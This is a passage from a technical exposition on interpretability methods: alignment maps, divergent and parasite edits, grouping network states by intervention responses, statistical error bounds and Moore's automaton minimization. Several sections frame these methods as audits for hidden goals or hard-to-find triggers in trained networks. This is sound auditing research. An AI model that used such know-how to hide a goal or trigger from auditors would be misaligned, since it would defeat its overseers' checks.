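The proof constructs a map that works much like a lookup table. Because each input produces different activations, the map can identify the input, calculate the value of the algorithm's variable, and store that value in one coordinate. After a swap, it can produce activations that make the network's output match the algorithm's. The remaining coordinates keep the information that later layers need. Sutter and colleagues describe the result as an extreme form of overfitting.

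They show that the second assumption holds with probability 1 for a transformer (the design behind most language models) with random weights, if one ignores numerical rounding. The third assumption can fail in theory, but language models seem able to produce all their outputs in practice.

A map might exist but be impossible to find, so they also trained some maps. In their first task, a small network received four short lists of numbers and had to determine whether the first two matched if and only if the last two matched. The network was over 99% accurate. For algorithms that first check whether a pair is equal, the accuracy of the swaps fell sharply at the third layer with linear maps but was nearly perfect at every layer with non-linear maps. An analyst using linear maps might conclude that the equality variable had disappeared or changed form by layer three, while one using non-linear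 maps would see no change. Even on a network with random weights, the most complex map reached over 80% accuracy.

The next experiment used Pythia, a family of language models with published copies from throughout training. The models had to complete sentences such as one in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records the order of the names.

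| Model | Does it learn the task? | Accuracy of swaps with a non-linear map |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, all sizes | No | 100% |
| 31 and 70 million parameters, trained | No | Lower than with random weights |
| 410 million parameters, throughout training | From about step 3,000 | Near-perfect with an eight-layer map |

A perfect score on random weights can't reflect a learned algorithm. The linear maps came close to perfect only on the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and their accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task. This pattern seems to favour linear maps, though Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify that intuition formally. The linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy.

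Two results limit how far the theorem applies in practice. One algorithm for the matching task, which copies the first list into a variable, scored about 50% under every map tested. The paper attributes this to the maps being too small. The non-linear map for the language task also scored poorly on sentences with names that didn't appear in training. Testing a map on new names, or on new examples of anything else a lookup table could memorise, is therefore a useful safeguard. The paper gives no general rule for how complex a map should be.

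The theorem affects what the analyst can say the classes mean. It doesn't change the classes themselves if the analyst fixes the repertoire beforehand, because signatures don't involve a proposed algorithm.

### Edits that push activations outside their normal range

Limiting the maps doesn't guarantee that the analyst can learn from an edit how the network ordinarily operates. Grant and colleagues (ICLR 2026) study edits that produce *divergent* activations, which are unlike any the network produces by itself.

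Swapping coordinates between activations can produce a point outside the region they came from. Suppose the activations for one class fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that enough swaps of this kind will produce a point outside any shape except a box aligned with the coordinate axes.

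They also tested three common methods on real models: adding the average difference between two classes, replacing activations with the reconstruction from a sparse autoencoder (a tool that breaks activations into simpler features), and swapping activations through a trained alignment map. In each case, the edited activations were further from natural activations than two samples of natural activations were from each other. This shows that divergence is common, but not that the published conclusions are wrong.

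A small network shows how divergence can mislead. Its four activations feed three units, and a positive total score means class A. To turn B into A, the analyst adds the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to each B state. The last row is a further calculation with the same weights.

| Activations | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first case: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
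| A, second case: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first case: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, second case: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first case, edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second case, edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average of the two A cases: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The edit works in both cases, but in the first it works through unit 3, which is inactive in every natural state. An analyst who looked only at the output would wrongly think they had found how the network recognises A.

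The same edited state can also behave differently from a natural one later. In the readout example, the first state is a natural A state and the second is the edited state. The edited state gives C once the third score rises by more than 0.75, while the natural state gives C only after a rise of more than 1.25. Grant and colleagues call this a *dormant* change, and finding every such change would require testing every context.

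One remedy is to move the edited activations to the nearest mixture of natural A states. In the example, the edit then no longer produces A, which Grant and colleagues take as confirmation that divergence caused the effect. This is less clear than it seems, because a mixture of natural states isn't necessarily a natural state. In the last row of the table, the nearest mixture is the average of the two A cases, and the network doesn't classify that average as A either.

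They mainly propose penalising divergence while training the alignment map. For each swap, they average natural activations that have the variable values the swap should produce, and penalise the map when the edited activations are far from that average. On a Llama-based language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced divergence without making the swaps less accurate. In a synthetic task, they trained one map only to match outputs and another only to stay near the averages. The distance between edited and natural activations was 0.032 for the first map, which had an accuracy of 99.7%, and 0.007 for the second, which had an accuracy of 99.9%. Maps with less divergence also tended to be more accurate on classes outside their training set, and differences in divergence accounted for 73% of the variation in that accuracy.

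These results on simple tasks are encouraging, but Grant and colleagues say that low divergence reduces the risk of hidden pathways without ruling them out. They recommend reporting how far edits diverge and repeating the edits in several contexts. In the slides for their talk, they add that the harm from divergence depends on what the researcher is claiming. A divergent edit might show that the network has a pathway that does something without showing that it is the pathway the network uses.

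### Parasite features

An edit can also mislead when the resulting activations look ordinary. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that correctly matches verbs to singular and plural subjects. One direction in its activations affects whether the verb is singular or plural. Another records whether the subject is a man or a woman, which does not affect the verb. An alignment map can join these directions so that swapping the subject's gender changes the verb from "is" to "are".

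Let the first coordinate be gender and the second be the verb direction, with a man at (−1, 0) and a woman at (1, 0). The analyst replaces the man's component along the diagonal (1, 1) with the woman's. This adds (1, 1) to the man's state, which gives (0, 1). Although the two original states differed only in gender, the swap has also moved the man's state along the verb direction. If it has moved far enough, the verb becomes plural.

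Sutter, Yao and colleagues call such a combination a *parasite feature*. In general, swapping one coordinate under a linear map changes the base state *h_b* to

*h_b* + ⟨*r*, *h_s* − *h_b*⟩ *w*,

where *h_s* is the source state. The direction *r* reads the difference between the two states, and *w* determines where the edit writes it. A rotation has to read and write along the same direction, while other linear maps can use different ones. They prove that a linear map with a parasite feature exists whenever one direction separates the inputs, another controls the output, and the groups of inputs are far enough apart compared with the spread inside each group. A second theorem covers rotations under stricter conditions.

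They then looked for parasites with a map barely more flexible than a rotation. It rotates the activations, then applies a linear transformation to just two of the resulting coordinates. In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, this map made gender control the verb more effectively than a rotation did, and the result was similar in Qwen2-1.5B. In GPT-2 Medium, the two kinds of map did about equally well, which may mean that the rotation had found a parasite too.

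The addition experiment is more worrying because researchers had seriously proposed that the model uses the variable being tested. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, and it might do so by storing whether to carry a one. If so, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable, but the slightly more flexible map succeeded, and this result could easily have been mistaken for a discovery.

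As a check, Sutter, Yao and colleagues trained maps to make the same carry information change the answer by each number from 1 to 9 instead of 10. Every version worked at least 96.6% of the time, although a real carry would not be expected to change an answer by 7, for example. When they moved states through the two coordinates and recorded the outputs, the direction that separated carry from no carry was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, by contrast, the singular and plural inputs already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs.

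The third check was to remove both coordinates. The model's accuracy on addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with 99.12% on average after removing random pairs of coordinates, so it could add almost as well without them. This is the weakest of the checks, because other components may compensate for what the analyst removes, as they do in GPT-2 small.

The paper provides these checks but no method for avoiding parasites. It also doesn't show that Llama lacks a carry variable, since the model could represent one in another form.

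For an analyst who uses signatures, a parasite is an unwanted distinguishing intervention. The combined swap makes "man" states and "woman" states lead to different verbs, although the difference between them doesn't affect the verb in the unedited network. The swap creates a connection that the network lacks, as copying *n* over *g* does in the eight-state network.

### Natural states and rare states

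An analyst could allow an edit only if it leaves the network in a state that some input also produces. Any split would then reflect a difference between states that can arise in use. This rule would exclude the edit that activated unit 3 and the arbitrary edits that put every state in its own class.

The rule wouldn't exclude every parasite. Sutter, Yao and colleagues note that an edit may produce a state the model reaches naturally, but from a different input. For example, editing the activations for a sentence about one man could produce activations like those for a sentence about several men. The rule would allow this edit, even though the claim that gender controls the verb would be false.

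The rule is also hard to apply, because an analyst can compare an edited state only with states from inputs they have tried, and a state missing from that sample may still occur on other inputs. This matters when looking for a hidden goal, which requires testing rare conditions. In the eight-state network, a filter based on ordinary prompts would reject *m* = 0 as unnatural and so rule out the edit that reveals *g*.

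This is a good argument against using a sample of ordinary activations to decide which edits to allow. It doesn't justify every strange edit, because a rare state differs from one that no input can produce. However, the analyst usually can't tell which kind of state an edit has produced.

It therefore makes sense to compute the classes twice, first with edits that stay close to observed states and then with the wider repertoire. The second partition refines the first, so the analyst can trace each new split to the edits that caused it and search for an input that produces the edited state. If they find one, the split reflects something that can happen in use. Otherwise the split remains unconfirmed, since the search may have missed the input. An auditor has reason to investigate many unconfirmed splits, because a false one wastes time but a merged class may hide the behaviour they are looking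 for. A researcher describing how a model normally adds numbers can be stricter about which splits to pursue.

### A checklist for stating a repertoire

Readers can compare classes from two studies only if they know how each analyst made these choices. A description of the choices can be short, as in the carry experiment by Sutter, Yao and colleagues.

| What to state | The carry experiment |
|---|---|
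| The internal state, and the inputs that produce it | Activations at layer 20 and the last token of two-digit sums that the model solves correctly |
| Where each edit goes | One of two learned coordinates |
| What value it puts there, and from which source | The value from a run on another sum |
| How many edits share a run, and when they happen | One edit, at the last token |
| The readout and any tolerance | The most likely number, which has to match exactly |
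| The class of alignment maps, and how the analyst trained and tested the map | A rotation and a two-coordinate linear map, with 34,400 training pairs and 1,000 test cases |
| How far edited states lie from natural ones | A plot of the natural states and the outputs around them |
| Which edits should fail if the explanation is right | Changing the answer by 1 to 9 instead of 10 |

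## Measuring the classes in real networks

An analyst can list all eight states of the toy network and try every intervention on each. A language model's activations can take too many values to list, so the analyst has to work with a sample of states and usually only part of the repertoire of interventions. The resulting partition is an estimate, which may group states from different classes or split states from the same class.

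### From runs to groups

The estimate takes four steps:

1. Run the network on a sample of inputs and save the state each time.
2. Restore each saved state, make one intervention, let the rest of the network run and record the readout. Repeating this for every intervention gives each state its signature.
3. For each pair of states, find the largest gap between their readouts under any intervention, and check whether it is within the tolerance.
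4. Group the states.

With 1,000 states and 200 interventions, the second step takes 200,000 runs. The third step compares 499,500 pairs, but it reuses the recorded signatures, so it needs no more runs.

Measurement error sets a lower limit on the tolerance. If each recorded readout may be off by up to 0.02, two states with the same true readout can appear 0.04 apart, and a tolerance below 0.04 could put them in different classes. A network without randomness gives the same probabilities every time, apart from rounding, so the error is tiny. The error is much larger when the readout is an estimate, such as how often the model refuses in 100 sampled answers.

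### The grouping rule is a further choice

Matching within a tolerance isn't transitive, so the matches alone don't determine the classes. For example, if the tolerance is 0.1 and three states have readouts of 0, 0.06 and 0.12 under a single intervention, the middle state matches both of the others, but they don't match each other. The table shows the classes that three rules produce from these states.

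| Rule | Classes | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Link every matching pair and follow the chains | All three together | A long chain can join states that are very far apart |
| Require every pair in a class to match | 0 with 0.06, or 0.06 with 0.12 | Nothing in the data favours one answer over the other |
| Round each readout down to a multiple of 0.1 | 0 with 0.06, and 0.12 alone | 0.099 and 0.101 fall into different classes |

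Under exact equality, adding interventions can only split classes. The same is true of chaining, because a new intervention can break links but can't create any, and of rounding, because the analyst compares the rounded readouts exactly.

When every pair in a class must match, an extra intervention can merge two states that the analyst had separated. Suppose the first intervention gives values of 0, 0.05 and 0.12 for states A, B and C, and the analyst joins the closest pair first. A and B form a class, and C stays alone because it is too far from A. A second intervention then gives 0, 0.08 and 0.08. Across both interventions, the largest gap is 0.08 between A and B but only 0.07 between B and C, so B now joins C and A stays alone.

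A sensible check is to regroup the states with another rule and a somewhat different tolerance. If a distinction disappears, it may have come from the grouping rather than the network.

### Wrong merges and wrong splits

A *wrong merge* puts two states in one class even though some intervention in the full repertoire separates them. This happens when the analyst hasn't tried that intervention, has set the tolerance too high, or has joined distant states through a chain of intermediate states. To look for wrong merges, the analyst can form the classes without some of the interventions, then apply those interventions and check whether members of the same class respond differently.

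A *wrong split* separates two states that no intervention in the full repertoire would separate. The usual causes are noise and a tolerance that is too low. The analyst can detect a wrong split by repeating the measurement, because the gap between the two states then vanishes.

Noise can cause wrong splits because a single large gap is enough to separate two states. Suppose a model refuses half the time from either of two states, and the analyst estimates each rate from 100 answers with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. Chance alone will produce a gap larger than the tolerance in about one comparison in seven. If the analyst tries 200 interventions of this kind, a wrong split is almost certain. Trying more interventions reduces wrong merges but increases wrong splits, unless the analyst also collects more answers for each readout or repeats the interventions that produced the gaps.

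### Counting the errors when the right classes are known

The rules of a board game determine which sequences of moves should count as the same state. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, used this to measure whether models had learned the states of the systems they were trained on. They counted errors made by the model, not by an analyst. A model makes a wrong split if it treats two routes to the same position differently, and a wrong merge if it treats two different positions alike.

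Their method applies the Myhill-Nerode idea directly. The interventions are further moves, and a move counts as permitted if the model gives it a probability above 0.01. To look for wrong splits in the board game Othello, they took two openings that lead to the same board and sampled 30 continuations from the model after one of them. The pair failed if any move in these continuations was not permitted after the other opening.

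To look for wrong merges, they took pairs of openings that lead to different boards and considered continuations that are legal after only one of them. *Recall* is the share of these continuations that the model also permits after only that opening. *Precision* is the share of the continuations the model permits after only one opening that are in fact legal after only that opening.

| Othello model | Pairs with the same board treated alike | Precision on different boards | Recall on different boards |
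|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Trained on championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Trained on synthetic games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Older tests missed this difference because the two trained models did about equally well on them. These tests checked whether a model's most probable next move was legal and whether a probe could recover the board from its activations. But when Vafa and colleagues replaced a tenth of the moves with random legal ones, the championship model completed only 5% of games without an illegal move, compared with 97% for the synthetic model.

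A model can score 0.00 and still keep fairly good track of the board, because a pair fails if even one move in 30 continuations has a probability of 0.011 after one opening and 0.009 after the other. A model trained to predict tournament moves may even predict better by separating two routes to the same board, since the earlier moves could carry information about the players. Its classes would then help with its training task even though they don't match the rules of Othello.

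The same study shows why short tests are not enough. A model trained on random routes through Manhattan almost never confused different positions (precision 0.99, recall 1.00). The model also treated every pair of routes to the same position alike when Vafa and colleagues tested only the next turn, but it did so for only half of the pairs when they tested longer continuations.

These were specialised networks trained on directions or game moves. The study also tested general language models on seating puzzles. Those models included GPT-4 and Llama 2, which are several generations old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The method still works for any system whose correct states are known.

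### How many explanations can pass the same tests

For most concepts in a language model, nobody has rules that give the correct classes, and many explanations may pass the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the explanations that passed for a network small enough to search exhaustively.

The network computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. A *circuit* is a part of the network that still connects inputs to an output. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit by itself and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to read each neuron in those circuits as a logic gate by dividing its activations into two classes, one that stands for 0 and one for 1. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent readings each, or 45,543 in total.

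They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for places in the network that might implement it. With only two candidate algorithms, they found 159 placements that passed every interchange intervention. Both algorithms had such placements, so even a perfect score could not show which one the network used.

When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that started with algorithms. No network had exactly one explanation in the circuit search. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but adding gates beyond about four did not reduce it further.

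These are all toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models may differ. But they also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s. Each of those circuits also works when attached to the untouched earlier layers, so the whole network has at least as many valid circuits.

As with unrestricted alignment maps, only the interpretation of the classes is ambiguous. Some of the rival explanations predict different results for untried interventions, so the analyst can try those interventions and rule out the explanations whose predictions fail.

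### Choosing the interventions that rule out explanations

*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) presents a procedure for doing this. At each step, the procedure finds the least demanding intervention for which the remaining explanations make different predictions, runs it on the network, and discards every explanation whose prediction was wrong. It stops when no intervention within the analyst's limits would distinguish between the remaining explanations.

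They tested it on toy networks that take three handwritten digits as input, each in red or green ink. The first digit is a pointer that selects the left of the other two digits if it is below 5, and the right one otherwise. The network has to output whether the selected digit is large (5 or more). In all the images that the auditor observes, large digits are red and small digits are green, so a network that uses colour gives the same answers as one that uses shape.

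Each network summarises each digit in a single bit, which divides four kinds of digit into two classes. There are four possible divisions:

| What the bit records | Small green | Small red | Large green | Large red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Colour | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Large and red | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Large or red | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The auditor can determine only the first and last columns of values by observation, because small red and large green digits never appear. Each of the three digits therefore has four possibilities, so 64 explanations fit everything the auditor has seen. The auditor can distinguish between them by recolouring a digit or replacing it with a digit of the other size.

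Khanzadeh and colleagues audited 50 such networks, using 50 images for each. The explanation a designer would hope for, that every bit records shape, fitted all the observations. Yet for five networks that had seen only matching colours in training, this explanation mispredicted 52% of the interventions that changed at most two variables. For 20 networks in which the researchers had planted randomly chosen divisions, it mispredicted 33% of such interventions. It did well only where training had included mismatched colours, with an error rate of 6% when one digit in 100 had a mismatched colour and 1% when at least one in ten did.

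More observations of the same kind can't fix this. Suppose two networks agree on all the observed images but disagree on a fraction *d* of the interventions. Any explanation the auditor chooses will have error rates for the two networks that add up to at least *d*, so it will be wrong about one of them on at least *d*/2 of the interventions. In this experiment, the minimum averaged 36%, however many images the auditor had collected.

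The budget limits how many variables one intervention may change. A larger budget covers more interventions, and the auditor only needs to run some of them. These are the averages for the 40 networks that one of the 64 explanations could describe:

| Most variables changed at once | Interventions covered | Interventions run | Total variables changed | Total if chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
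| 1 | 6 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 5.1 |
| 2 | 21 | 5.8 | 8.6 | 25.9 |
| 3 | 41 | 6.1 | 9.4 | 39.2 |

With a budget of one edit, the auditor can't find out how the network reads the digit that the pointer didn't select, because editing that digit has no effect unless the pointer changes too. A budget of two allows both edits. A budget of three extends the guarantee to 20 more interventions for very little extra work, at least in networks this simple.

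If one of the 64 explanations is correct, every explanation left at the end makes the right prediction for every intervention within the budget. The researchers checked this by running all of those interventions, and it held in all 53,496 audits where one of the 64 was correct. The guarantee doesn't cover interventions that exceed the budget.

Another version used continuous colours and counted two predictions as equal if their output probabilities differed by at most 0.05. For small colour changes, the auditor had to run about 14 of the 212 possible interventions. The guarantee again held whenever the correct explanation was among the candidates, but 12% of the results were wrong when it wasn't.

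The remaining ten of the 50 networks have a bit for the pointer that correctly records the digit's size, but their output ignores it and depends on a separate reading of the pointer. A probe would find size in that bit, and in all 64 explanations, that bit affects the output. When Khanzadeh and colleagues let the procedure edit the bits as well as the image, with a budget of two, it reached a confident but wrong conclusion every time. In one audit, it flipped the pointer's bit to make the output depend on the left digit. The output stayed the same, and the procedure counted this as evidence about the left digit.

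Twenty further interventions, chosen at random, exposed the error in 93% of these cases. In general, if an explanation is wrong for a fraction *ρ* of interventions, the analyst needs about ln(1/*β*)/*ρ* random tests to keep the chance of missing the error down to *β*. For example, if an explanation is wrong for 10% of interventions, the analyst needs about 30 tests to keep that chance down to 5%. It seems best to run some tests where the explanations disagree and others at random, in case all the explanations share the same mistake.

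### Error bounds when the analyst adapts

Analysts rarely decide on all their tests in advance. They watch the results come in, follow up on suspicious ones and stop when the answer looks clear. Ordinary confidence intervals don't account for this, because someone who keeps checking has many chances to stop on a result that looks clear only by chance. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* gives error bounds that remain valid when analysts work this way.

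The method requires the analyst to state how likely each intervention is to be chosen, and to give every test a score between 0 and 1. The score might be 1 if two states respond differently and 0 if they match, so that its average is the share of interventions that separate them. With a fixed number of tests *n*, the estimated average lies within

√(ln(2/*δ*) / 2*n*)

of the true one with probability at least 1 − *δ*. For a margin of 0.05 and 95% confidence, this takes 738 tests.

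To allow for constant checking, the method divides the permitted error probability, *δ*, among all the possible stopping points. The *n*th check gets 6*δ*/(π²*n*²), and these shares add up to *δ* over infinitely many checks. This makes the margin wider. After 5,000 tests it is 0.046, compared with 0.019 for an analyst who had committed to 5,000 tests from the start.

The method also lets the analyst test more often the interventions that look likely to reveal a failure, as long as each result is reweighted. Suppose interventions A and B should each make up half the tests, but B looks more likely to reveal a failure. The analyst follows the original plan 70% of the time and picks B the other 30%, so B now makes up 65% of the tests. If B always fails and A never does, a plain average would give a failure rate of 65%. Multiplying each result by its intended probability and dividing by its actual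 one gives the correct rate, 0.65 × (0.5/0.65) = 50%. Because the analyst still follows the original plan 70% of the time, no weight can exceed 1/0.7, or about 1.43.

Imaginary bets give tighter bounds. For each possible value of the average, a gambler starts with one pound and bets on whether the next scores will be above or below that value. If the value is correct, the bets are fair, and the gambler's chance of ever reaching 20 pounds is at most 5%. The analyst can rule out any value whose gambler reaches 20 pounds. When the scores vary little, the gamblers for wrong values reach 20 pounds sooner, so the analyst needs fewer tests.

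The paper tested a set of 13 attention heads in GPT-2 small on the name-completion task by copying their activations from a normal prompt into a run on a corrupted one. The betting method needed 102 tests to establish that copying these activations restored at least 90% of the normal behaviour on average, while the simpler method needed 1,875.

In the paper's other experiment, on a small network that classifies handwritten digits, the result depended heavily on which interventions the analyst included. A version with half the units in one layer removed agreed with the original about 99% of the time when each remaining unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% of the time when the chance was 50%. Adaptive sampling didn't always help. With the 10% chance, it raised the number of tests needed to confirm 90% agreement from 64 to 131, because there were few failures to find.

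An analyst who compares many pairs of states needs a stricter standard for each comparison. The paper's simplest correction is to divide *δ* by the number of comparisons. For the 499,500 pairs among 1,000 states, this raises the number of tests from 738 to about 3,360, less than five times as many. The analyst can use the same interventions for every state.

The harder problem is that these bounds concern averages, while two states count as different if even one intervention separates them. If one intervention in 1,000 does so, an analyst who tries 300 at random has a 74% chance of missing the difference. Trying about 3,000 random interventions would reduce that chance to 5%. An analyst can use the bounds to show that interventions that separate two states are rare, but not that there are none.

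### Comparing two networks

Researchers may also want to know whether two networks work the same way, for example so they can study a small model in place of a large one. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) compare networks without first describing how either one works.

To compare two networks, an analyst makes altered versions of each by intervening on components that don't affect the task, so each version should still work in the same way as the original. The analyst then measures how close two networks are by how well a linear transformation can turn one's activations into the other's. If the two original networks work differently, each should be closer to its own altered versions than to the other network. If they work in the same way, each should be closer to its own versions only about half the time. The resulting score,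 called *congruity*, is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on 600 toy networks that check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. They designed six methods for the task, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Congruity was high between networks that used the same method. It also reflected how similar the methods were, averaging 0.43 among the four sorting methods but only 0.01 between sorting and counting methods.

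They then compared pretrained language models on the name-completion task, using ten altered versions of each model and 200 sentences. The models came from the GPT-2 and Pythia families and had up to about 2.8 billion parameters. Earlier research had found that the two families use different circuits. Average congruity was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but 0.13 between them. However, two of the smaller Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models.

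Ten versions were therefore enough to show a large difference between the families, but they may not be enough for a precise score. The formula for a fixed number of tests guarantees a congruity score accurate to within 0.2 after 185 independent rounds of comparison, and ten versions can't provide that many. The difference between the two families is more convincing than the score for any single pair because it is based on many pairs.

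The comparison also requires knowing which components are irrelevant to the task. Sun and Toneva identified these from earlier work on the same models. For a new task, the analyst would first have to find a circuit, and there may be many candidates, as with the 85 in the XOR network.

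## When adding interventions must stop changing the classes

Adding interventions can split classes but never merge them, so an analyst who stops too early may leave different states in the same class. The goal is a *stable partition*, one that no further intervention of a stated kind can split. If ten added interventions in a row split nothing, the partition may be stable, or the analyst may not yet have tried an intervention that would split it. To tell which, the analyst needs to know something more about the states, the interventions or the readout. Below, readouts count as equal only if they are identical, unless a tolerance is given.

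### A finite set of states

Before any measurement, all *N* states are in one class. Each added intervention that splits a class raises the number of classes by at least one, and there can never be more than *N* classes, so at most *N* − 1 additions can split a class. Once there are *k* classes, at most *N* − *k* further additions can split one.

Some repertoires reach this limit. If each intervention makes the network output 1 in one particular state and 0 in all the others, each addition separates a single state from the rest, and the analyst needs *N* − 1 of them. But in the eight-state network, three well-chosen interventions were enough.

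The proof limits how many splits can happen, but not when they happen. In the eight-state network, adding "set *t* to 1" caused no split, but then adding "set *m* to 0" did. An analyst who stopped after the first addition that caused no split would have missed the hidden goal. Such a run of additions without a split can have any length, because the analyst could try any number of edits to *t* before editing *m*.

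### Tests built from repeatable steps

An unchanged partition is much stronger evidence when the analyst builds every test from a fixed list of steps. Each step must map every state to a state in the same set. A test is a sequence of steps, possibly empty, followed by a readout. For a finite automaton, the steps are its input letters.

*Minimization of automata* (Berstel, Boasson and colleagues, 2010) describes Edward Moore's method for this situation. The method groups the states by their immediate readouts, then by their readouts after at most one step, then after at most two, and so on. It stops after the first round that leaves the classes unchanged.

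To see why stopping there is safe, write *s* ~ₕ *s′* if two states give the same readout after every sequence of at most *h* steps, and *s*·*a* for the state that step *a* produces from *s*. Then

*s* ~ₕ₊₁ *s′* if and only if *s* ~ₕ *s′* and *s*·*a* ~ₕ *s′*·*a* for every step *a*.

This holds because any non-empty sequence of at most *h* + 1 steps is a first step *a* followed by at most *h* more. Running the whole sequence from *s* gives the same readout as running the remaining steps from *s*·*a*.

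Now suppose that round *h* + 1 changes nothing.

1. The classes of round *h* + 2 depend only on the classes of round *h* + 1.
2. Those are the same as the classes of round *h*, so the rule gives the same result as it did one round earlier.
3. Round *h* + 2 therefore changes nothing either, and the same argument covers every later round.

So if one round leaves the classes unchanged, no sequence of these steps, however long, can split them. *On the Average Complexity of Moore's State Minimization Algorithm* (Bassino, David and Nicaud, 2009) lists this among the standard properties of the method, along with a limit on the number of rounds. For a machine with *n* states and a yes-or-no readout, at most *n* − 2 rounds after the initial grouping can split a class. The initial grouping gives two classes (if it gives only one, nothing ever splits), and each round that splits a class adds at least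 one more, up to a maximum of *n* classes.

The following machine has five states and two steps.

| State | Readout | After "advance" | After "reset" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | B | A |
| B | 0 | C | A |
| C | 0 | D | E |
| D | 1 | D | E |
| E | 0 | B | A |

Moore's method gives these classes:

| Longest test | Classes | What caused the split |
|---|---|---|
| No steps | {A, B, C, E}, {D} | Only D gives 1 |
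| One step | {A, B, E}, {C}, {D} | "Advance" takes C to D |
| Two steps | {A, E}, {B}, {C}, {D} | "Advance" takes B to C |
| Three steps | {A, E}, {B}, {C}, {D} | No split |

A and E stay in the same class because "advance" takes both to B and "reset" takes both to A. Since the round left the classes unchanged, longer sequences cannot separate them either.

A round counts as unchanged only if the analyst has tried every step on the list. The output after "reset" is 0 from all five states, so an analyst who added only that test to the initial grouping would see no change and might stop with two classes.

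The slowest machines take all *n* − 2 rounds. One example is a lock with a 20-digit code that returns to the start after any wrong digit. It has 21 states, one for each number of correct digits entered so far. Someone who can only type codes may need to try 10²⁰ of them. An analyst who can put the lock directly into each state and try each of the ten digits needs only 210 measurements to learn every transition. Moore's method then separates the state that is one digit from opening, then the state that is two digits away, and so on for 19 rounds. The secret code affects every round, but mostly through states that a person typing at random would be very unlikely to reach.

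In most machines, the classes stop changing sooner. Bassino and colleagues prove that for random automata the average number of rounds grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of states. This result is little help to an analyst looking for a trigger that was designed to be hard to find, because such a trigger may resemble the lock more than a random machine.

The same counting shows how long tests must be to compare two machines. In an exercise, Cristopher Moore has readers prove that two automata with *n*₁ and *n*₂ states accept the same strings if they agree on every string shorter than *n*₁ × *n*₂. If the analyst instead treats the pair as one machine with *n*₁ + *n*₂ states, strings of up to *n*₁ + *n*₂ − 2 letters are enough. For two ten-state machines, this lowers the maximum length from 99 letters to 18.

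### When edits to a network qualify

Edits to a network satisfy Moore's conditions if three things are true:

- The analyst can make every edit on the list again after any other edit.
- The state contains everything that affects later edits and readouts.
- The analyst compares all the states that the edits can produce.

The eight-state network doesn't qualify as it stands, because *m* lies outside the state. Including *m* gives 16 states, and "set *m* to 0" then turns one state into another. If the available steps are "set *t* to 1" and "set *m* to 0", the method finds two classes with no steps, six with one step and six with two. Longer sequences of these steps can't split the classes further. The six classes separate states by *t*, *g* and *m*, except that *m* makes no difference when *g* is 0.

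Moore's method also handles the version of the network with two copies of *m*, because it considers the full set of states. In states where one copy is already 0, a single edit reveals *g*, so the classes change in the first round and the analyst knows to continue. Two-step tests then separate the states where both copies are 1. An analyst who looked only at those states would see no change after single edits.

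In a trained network, overwriting neurons in one layer qualifies, because each edit turns that layer's activations into other activations of the same layer. Combining edits at layers 5 and 20 doesn't qualify unless the analyst includes the planned later edits in the state, because an edit at layer 20 leaves the layer-5 state unchanged and alters only how it is processed later. Adding tokens to a prompt qualifies if the state is everything the model retains from the text so far, though that makes the set of states enormous.

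Comparing all the states is the hard part. Suppose the analyst can only add 0.5 at each step to the earlier neuron, which triggers "yes" when it exceeds 1, and has sampled just two states, with values of −4.8 and −4.3. Both give "no" after each of the first ten steps. The eleventh takes them to 0.7 and 1.2, and only the second gives "yes". The classes in the sample therefore stay the same for ten rounds, although each round would have split a class in the full set of values. Tests of only the next turn were misleading in the same way for the model trained on routes through Manhattan.

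### Infinitely many states

Moore's argument that an unchanged round is final also holds when there are infinitely many states. A finite set of states guarantees that such a round will occur, but with infinitely many states the classes may keep splitting forever.

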